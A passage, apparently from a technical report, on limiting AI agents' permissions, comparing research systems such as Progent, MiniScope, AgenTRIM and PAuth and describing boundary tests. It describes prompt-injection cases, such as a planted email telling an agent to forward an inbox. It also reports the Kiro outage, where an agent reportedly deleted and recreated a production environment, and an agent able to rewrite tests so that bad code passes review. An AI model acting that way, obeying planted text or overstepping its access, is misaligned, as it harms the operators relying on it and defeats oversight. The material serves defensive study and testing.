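Suppose the retailer saves its engineers time by adding a review agent that approves small fixes when the test report shows they passed. The review agent can't write fixes, while the sales-report agent can write both the fix and the test report but can't approve anything. Each agent's permissions are reasonable, but the sales-report agent controls the evidence the review agent relies on. A mistaken test report would be enough to release bad code, even without an attacker.

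In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) offers a way to search for such combinations before agents start work. Least privilege limits what one identity can access. Parisel proposes a corresponding limit, called least autonomy, that also takes into account what becomes possible when an agent influences others.

The method represents a company as a tree. The whole company is at depth 0, its divisions are at depth 1, and individual resources such as files and queues are at the ends of the branches. For two different resources:

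distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Before adjusting for sensitivity, each additional level that two resources share divides the distance between them by four, so resources in the same team are much closer together than resources in different divisions.

One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When they share a resource, Parisel measures the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the company sets, Parisel draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

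Parisel then looks for three dangerous patterns:

- An agent can approve access for another agent that it also influences.
- An agent can influence the one that approves its access.
- A chain of influence connects parts of the company that policy requires to be separate.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it has none of these patterns, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance.

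In one of Parisel's examples, a payments agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a queue of signing authorizations. A release agent can read that queue and the engineering department's release manifest. The payments agent's authority over the queue can open access to the manifest.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a shared resource | The payments agent writes to the queue and the release agent reads it |
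| Measure the distance from wire transfers to the manifest | 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875 |
| Compare it with the threshold for influence, 0.21875 | It reaches the threshold, so the analysis draws an arrow |
| Compare each agent's span with the individual limit, 0.5 | Both agents pass |
| Look for approval combined with influence | The pair fails |

Finance and engineering both belong to the Operations division, so D is 1, and both resources have a sensitivity of 1.75. Someone reviewing either agent alone would find nothing wrong, but Parisel's method flags the pair.

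Parisel tested the method only on one invented company with ten agents, and built the example to contain the patterns. The example shows how the calculation works, but not how often the method would find real dangers or raise false alarms at an actual company.

Depending on the threshold, the analysis could miss the retailer's problem. Two resources in the same smallest unit of Parisel's tree are at most 2 × 2^−7 apart, or about 0.016. If everything the sales-report agent can write and the review agent can read sits in one such unit, the example's threshold would exclude their relationship, so the analysis would never check it for a dangerous pattern. A lower threshold would include it, along with many harmless relationships that someone would have to review.

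The formula for shared resources also doesn't account for what the second agent can write, so an agent that reads instructions from a nearby file and can delete a distant database might receive no arrow. The distance is the same whether an agent can read a resource or destroy it, a limitation Parisel acknowledges. The model also leaves out timing and conditional approvals.

The computation is manageable. For n agents with up to m permissions each, it checks at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of permissions for shared resources, or 36,000 pairs for ten agents with 20 permissions each. Keeping an accurate list of who can influence and approve what is harder, and the company has to repeat the analysis whenever permissions or workflows change.

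Once it has found the combination, the retailer can break it up without changing either agent's model. The deployment pipeline should run the tests and write the report somewhere the sales-report agent can't edit. The tests need the same protection, because an agent that can rewrite a failing test still controls the result.

### Permitted but wrong

The sales-report agent is allowed to restart a failed job through the narrow tool that the platform team built. One night the job loses its connection and stops, and the agent reruns it at 2:30 a.m. One shop's figures haven't arrived yet, and the job counts that shop's sales as zero. The managers open a report that looks complete, but its total is too low.

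The tool carried out the rerun because the request met every condition in its policy. The same request at 4 a.m., after the missing figures arrived, would have produced a correct report. A rule based only on identity, action and resource must allow both requests or deny both.

The platform team could add a condition that every shop's figures must have arrived. That would prevent a repeat of this mistake, but only because someone now knows about it. Scott makes the related point that security staff often don't know whether a dataset suits a business task. The people responsible for the data may know, so they should help write the conditions.

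The retailer needs checks on results to catch mistakes nobody has anticipated. A program could hold back the report if any shop's total is less than half its usual figure for that weekday. This would catch the missing shop but probably not a currency rate that is wrong by 3%. Keeping earlier versions of the report would let an engineer undo the mistake, but not the orders managers had placed because of it.

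Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and linked a crash to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon disputed this account, according to Fortune, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that a user error unrelated to AI caused it. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting.

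Whatever part AI played in the outage, permission to read a wiki includes permission to read its outdated pages. Amazon also said its systems had let the error have "broader impact than it should have". A platform can limit the impact of an error, for example by applying a change to a few servers first and stopping if customers' orders begin to fail.

### Kiro and the misconfigured role

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, someone sets the rules incorrectly. In December 2025, an AWS service stopped working in one region after what Amazon calls a misconfigured role. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

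According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's account, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without human intervention. The newspaper also reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers hadn't needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require.

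Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the interruption on "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting.

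The newspaper also reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the argument over blame suggests, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do and Amazon describes why the platform allowed it. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't address the agent's reported decision to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is enough to establish how much the agent's judgement contributed.

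The accounts largely agree that the engineer's role was too broad and that an agent sharing its permissions could do anything the role allowed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. Giving Kiro a separate identity with narrower permissions could have stopped the agent from deleting it, even if the engineer's role remained misconfigured. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

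Misconfiguration has also undermined isolation at an AI laboratory. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

Reading the agent's policy won't reveal every such mistake, because the fault may be in a network route, a forgotten credential, or a storage bucket whose own policy grants the agent access despite its boundary. The retailer also has to test what the agent can actually do.

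### Testing a boundary with harmless targets

A boundary test attempts a forbidden action and checks that the platform refuses it. The tester has to choose a target that can be safely altered or lost if the boundary fails. Trying to delete the live order table would be a poor test, because the orders would be destroyed if the platform allowed it.

A dummy table may not work either. PostgreSQL grants access table by table, so a refusal to change the dummy wouldn't prove that the order table is safe. The team can instead send the real table a command that matches no rows:

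```
BEGIN;
UPDATE shop.orders SET amount = amount WHERE false;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL checks permission before it looks for rows, so the read-only role should receive a "permission denied" error. If the role can write, the command succeeds but changes no orders. The last line rolls back the transaction in case the command triggers another change in the database. The team should try the test on a copy first, because a rollback can't undo an email or a request sent to another system.

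The test should run from the agent's own machine, with its usual credential and network connection, but with a script sending every request in place of the model. If an engineer asks the agent to change an order and it declines, the database never receives a request, and the test shows only that a convention held. The script should also try the other routes available to the agent, such as a direct connection that bypasses the gateway.

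When a test attempts a forbidden update, the resulting error may come from an expired password or a misspelled table name rather than from the boundary. The test script should therefore confirm that the same credential can perform a permitted read and that the error gives the expected reason for the refusal. An engineer can run the same update with an authorized account to check that the command is valid. The refused attempt should also appear in the log and trigger any alert the platform team has set up.

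Each kind of failure needs its own test:

| What could fail | Harmless attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited identity | Switch from the agent's role to a human test role that has no permissions | AWS refuses the switch |
| Confused deputy | Ask the customer-service agent to change an invented order on behalf of the sales-report agent | The correction tool refuses the request |
| Combined permissions | Submit a false "passed" report with a code change that does nothing | The repository blocks the release |
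| Permitted but wrong | Run a copy of the job in the workspace with one shop's figures missing | The check on results holds back the report |
| Misconfiguration | Send the update that matches no rows | The database denies permission |

In the confused-deputy test, the model running the customer-service agent may decline to pass the request to the tool, which leaves the tool untested. The team should therefore also send a request directly to the tool, with the sales-report agent recorded as the one that started it.

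Scott suggests that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate what happens when an authorized agent requests data its task doesn't require. The system might block the request or only report it afterwards. The retailer can test this by having the agent request an invented customer's record from a table that the sales report doesn't use. If the agent can retrieve the record with its credential, the boundary is too wide, even if the system sends an alert afterwards.

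The platform team should repeat the tests after any change to a policy, network route or credential, and on a regular schedule to catch unreported changes. It should add a test after each incident. If an attempt to cross a boundary succeeds during a test, the team should withdraw the agent's access until the cause is found, since the agent could already have crossed the boundary the same way.

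## What do tight permissions cost, and can they be fitted to each task?

A boundary test shows whether the platform blocks what it should, but not how much useful work it also blocks. Suppose the retailer's sales job fails because a supplier has changed its product codes. The explanation is in the supplier table, which the agent has never needed before and can't read. The database refuses the query at 2 a.m., as designed, so the agent stops and the managers have no report in the morning.

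### What a refusal costs

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls it "insufficient agency" when an agent lacks the tools its task requires. The paper argues that defences against prompt injection often stop attacks by restricting tools too much, so agents complete less work.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If the platform wrongly refused a hypothetical 1% of legitimate calls, and the refusals were independent, a task of 30 such calls would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, chance of at least one wrongful refusal. An agent can often finish another way, but a team that tracks only the share of calls refused will underestimate the share of tasks affected.

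Writing a policy also takes considerable security expertise, and policies written in advance often don't suit what an agent turns out to need, according to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that handwritten policies remain prone to error even when software helps to check them. The retailer can probably write a policy for one agent with one job, but a company that gives every employee a general assistant can't write one for each request.

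Delay depends mostly on who or what decides the permissions. Zhu and colleagues timed requests that involved several applications. An agent with no permission system took 4.9 seconds on average. Choosing the permissions with a solver raised this to 5.2 seconds, and asking GPT-5 to choose them raised it to 20.5 seconds. These times don't include any time spent waiting for a person.

People also work around limits that get in their way. According to Zhu and colleagues, users who must configure an agent's permissions themselves often grant too many for convenience, and may in effect give it full access. So a limit that is too tight can leave an agent with more access than a slightly looser one would.

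### The case for looser permissions

Those who favour looser permissions argue that an agent is valuable because it can take steps nobody planned. If the retailer could list every table and action in advance, it could write an ordinary script instead. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of agent developers, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the features that made their systems agents, such as autonomy, adaptability and tool use.

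People also give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to fill in the rest. Later in their GitLab example, Christodorescu and colleagues have the agent discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and summarize both, an ability they call highly desirable. An agent whose role covered only issue 745 could not have given this better answer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) likewise argues that a useful agent needs authority that can change.

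The argument applies especially to the retailer on nights when something new goes wrong. Engineers already know how to fix the common failures, so the agent saves them the most time on an unfamiliar one. But on those nights, a role based on past failures is most likely to lack a permission the agent needs.

This argument supports broad read access and freedom in the workspace more than it supports broad write access in production. An agent that reads something unplanned might find the supplier's new codes, but PocketOS lost its database to an unplanned write. The authorization drift study also found that agents could usually have avoided the extra access they took.

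Just-in-time access is a partial answer, but someone has to work out which permissions to request. Several research systems try to derive them from the task.

### How Progent writes a policy during the task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the agent's policy and ordinary software enforces it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever tasks are in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

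1. The policy-writing model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails in the user's Slack.
3. The policy-writing model decides whether the search might call for a new policy, without seeing what the search returned. If it decides yes, it reads the result and proposes one. Here it adds tools for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message.
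4. A solver compares the two policies, much as AWS's check does. A policy that allows nothing new takes effect immediately. A wider one, like this one, needs approval from a person or from a setting that accepts all widenings, refuses all of them or decides tool by tool.
5. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to her, which needs no approval.
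6. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to send it, but no rule allows that, so the software blocks the call and tells the agent to finish the task another way.

As in Cedar, a rule that forbids a call overrides any that allow it, and the software blocks a call that no rule matches. The planted email might also fool the policy-writing model into proposing permission to send email, but the solver would flag that as a widening. If A(P) is again the set of calls that policy P allows, then between approvals:

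A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The sign ⊇ means that the first set contains the second, so the agent's permissions can shrink or stay the same but can't grow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results are dated, because both the agent and the policy-writing model were GPT-4o from August 2024. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, though GPT-4o still wrote the policies.

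In the main tests, Progent automatically accepted every widening of permissions. This setting was meant to imitate a careless user, but it also means the solver's check stopped nothing. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Its first policy, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

The figure fell to zero with human review, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers or add an attacker's address. That assumption is generous, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. They also excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because a policy that allows hotel bookings can't detect a bad choice of hotel.

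On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all of them. That is a reason to have people write the policy for an agent with one fixed job, such as the retailer's.

### How MiniScope chooses among existing permissions

MiniScope selects from permissions that services already offer through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Each of these permissions, called a scope, covers a group of operations, such as those needed to read a calendar.

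1. Before any task, MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to record which scopes allow which operations. It ranks one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more.
2. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the agent doesn't already hold those scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
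5. MiniScope intercepts each call and compares it with the granted scopes. If they cover the call, MiniScope attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never sees, and forwards it.

The solver works on this problem:

minimize the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s, so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if the solver chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and cost(s) is the number of operations the scope allows. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and allows 3 operations. Another covers the second call and allows 4 different operations. A third covers both calls and allows 5. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would allow 7 operations, so the solver chooses the third scope.

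Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope that allows only deletion has a lower cost in the formula than one that allows three kinds of reading, unless a developer changes the costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If one set gives access to a user's files and another gives access to their contacts at the same cost, the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

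Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with a user who asks an agent to answer the latest email, which contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to the mailbox, and the user refuses. If the instruction had been to also send the reply to another address, the scope for sending mail would already have covered it. The researchers say that MiniScope doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that stay within a granted scope.

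The MiniScope evaluation compared its solver with language models on model-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When a request involved several applications, GPT-5 chose scopes that allowed on average 12% more operations than the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose scopes that allowed 47% more. The comparison treats the solver's answer as correct, so it can't reveal the solver's mistakes. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. The evaluation doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

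The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The scopes included permission to change and delete emails, though the product was advertised only for reading them.

### Permissions for one step or one exact call

AgenTRIM adjusts which tools an agent can use at every step. Before deployment, it lists the tools in the agent's code, runs them to check what they do, and by default labels a tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes outside the agent. During a task, an agent that proposes only low-risk calls keeps all its low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it asked for, and a language model judges each call. If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait.

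So a manipulated agent can get a dangerous tool by proposing to use it, and only the judge can then stop the call. The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws on earlier tools' output, so planted text could still reach the judge.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions. Fewer attacks succeeded with AgenTRIM than with the benchmark's own defences, and its agent completed more tasks than an unprotected one. They also report that AgenTRIM kept more of the agent's usefulness than Progent and other recent systems did. They took those systems' results from the original papers, so different test conditions may explain some of the gap.

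*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that narrows permission to an exact call. An OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. With PAuth, each service receives the user's task and uses a language model to work out which call to expect.

Suppose the user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account." Chase's server derives a rule that the payment must go to Citi and equal a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 because the user's original request counts as approval, but it asks the user before paying $101. Once the model has translated the task into a rule, checking individual calls doesn't require a model.

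On AuthBench, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built from AgentDojo, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls with altered amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. The researchers assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully and that each service's model translates it correctly. Those assumptions suit a payment better than a diagnostic task such as "Find out why last night's sales report failed", where the queries the agent needs depend on what it reads in the log.

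### When the request leads to the wrong policy

All four systems must infer what a task requires, using text that may be vague or malicious. If an engineer asks the retailer's agent to "sort out the sales data", a model could reasonably conclude that the agent is allowed to correct live orders. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can give Progent too broad a policy.

The user's request can also contain an attacker's text. Progent trusts whatever the user submits, but an engineer might paste in a customer's complaint that contains planted instructions. The model would then read those instructions while writing the first policy, when there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

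*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that planted text in a tool's result could loosen Progent's policy later in the task. The solver should flag such a change, but an approver could still accept it. Shi and colleagues tested this by planting text that told the model to allow more tools, and they automatically approved every change that loosened the policy. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often, again because the model usually didn't propose the dangerous change.

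*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Text the agent reads later can't raise that ceiling. The drawback for the retailer is that the model has to predict which tables matter before the agent has opened the log containing that information.

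*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. If asked to be stricter, such a model might remove a permission the agent needs and leave a dangerous one in place.

A fixed outer limit bounds the harm from a policy that is too wide. If M is the set of permissions the model proposes and B is the boundary that the platform team controls:

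effective permissions = M ∩ B

Suppose the task requires {read logs, read orders}, and the sets are:

- M: {read orders, read exchange rates, read payroll, write production}
- B: {read logs, read orders, read exchange rates, write workspace}

The agent can read orders and exchange rates. The boundary has removed its access to payroll and its permission to write to production. The agent doesn't need exchange rates, but the platform team had already accepted the risk of letting it read them. It will probably fail because it can't read the logs, which the model left out of the policy, and an outer limit can't add missing permissions.

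On AWS, the program that starts the agent could supply M as the session policy, and the permissions boundary could serve as B. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar design. A role sets the ceiling, a classifier judges what the task needs, and further rules prohibit dangerous combinations of permissions.

Progent's fixed policies are a weaker limit. The software checks them first, but if they neither allow nor forbid a call, the model's policy decides. The fixed policies therefore block only calls that someone has explicitly forbidden, although Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed one. In the AgentDojo test, the fixed policy forbade nothing. The retailer should keep its boundary in the database and the cloud platform, whose checks apply regardless of what the model's policy allows.

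### Does a person have to approve every action?

Two US officials disagreed about how closely people need to supervise AI tools at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

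Rojas said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges or roles, so he wasn't arguing for wide permissions. Phogat's position could mean either that someone approves every call or that someone supervises the work as a whole, and the two would take very different amounts of staff time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would require confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. In the Progent tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval. The two figures count different things, so they don't show which system requires less work from users. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls and end up turning on automatic approval, which fits what Anthropic found among Claude Code users.

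Rojas is therefore probably right that approving every step won't last. But monitoring, or the kill switch that an industry speaker recommended at the same event, may come too late for actions that nobody can undo. The retailer can let the platform decide on calls within the boundary and have people review only requests to widen it. At night, such a request can wait until morning unless the report is important enough to wake someone.

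### What a fair evaluation would measure

Refusing every call stops every attack, so attack success alone is not enough to judge a system by. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. A fair evaluation would test for these three properties and measure the drawbacks of enforcement, by asking questions like these about the four systems.

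| Criterion | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prevention | How many attacks succeed, including attacks on the policy-writing model? | Progent's tests with planted requests for more tools |
| False denials | How many legitimate tasks fail because of a refusal? | PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks |
| User burden | How often must people decide, and how often do they decide correctly? | MiniScope's simulated confirmations cover only how often |
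| Latency | How much longer does a task take, including waits for approval? | MiniScope's 1% to 6% leaves out those waits |
| Compatibility with existing identity systems | Can the company keep its current accounts, roles and services? | MiniScope uses existing scopes, while PAuth needs each service to check calls in a new way |
| Preservation of audit records | Can an investigator see who or what authorized each call? | Progent's successive policies would show this if the platform kept them with the approvals |

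A fair comparison would also run every system with the same current models and on real users' requests. AgentDojo's tasks are artificial, and Zhu and colleagues used a model to write theirs because real requests were scarce and private. Generated requests may be clearer than the ones engineers type in a hurry, which would make the right policy easier to derive.

The retailer could test the system on the 20 jobs that failed over three months. For each job, it would give the system only what was known when the job stopped, then compare the resulting policy with the permissions the engineer used in the repair. Missing permissions would show how often the agent would have been stuck, and surplus ones would show what a mistake or an attacker could have reached. The retailer should test its handwritten role the same way. If that role covers as many repairs as the generated policies do, and its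 surplus permissions could do little harm, the retailer doesn't need a model to write its policies.
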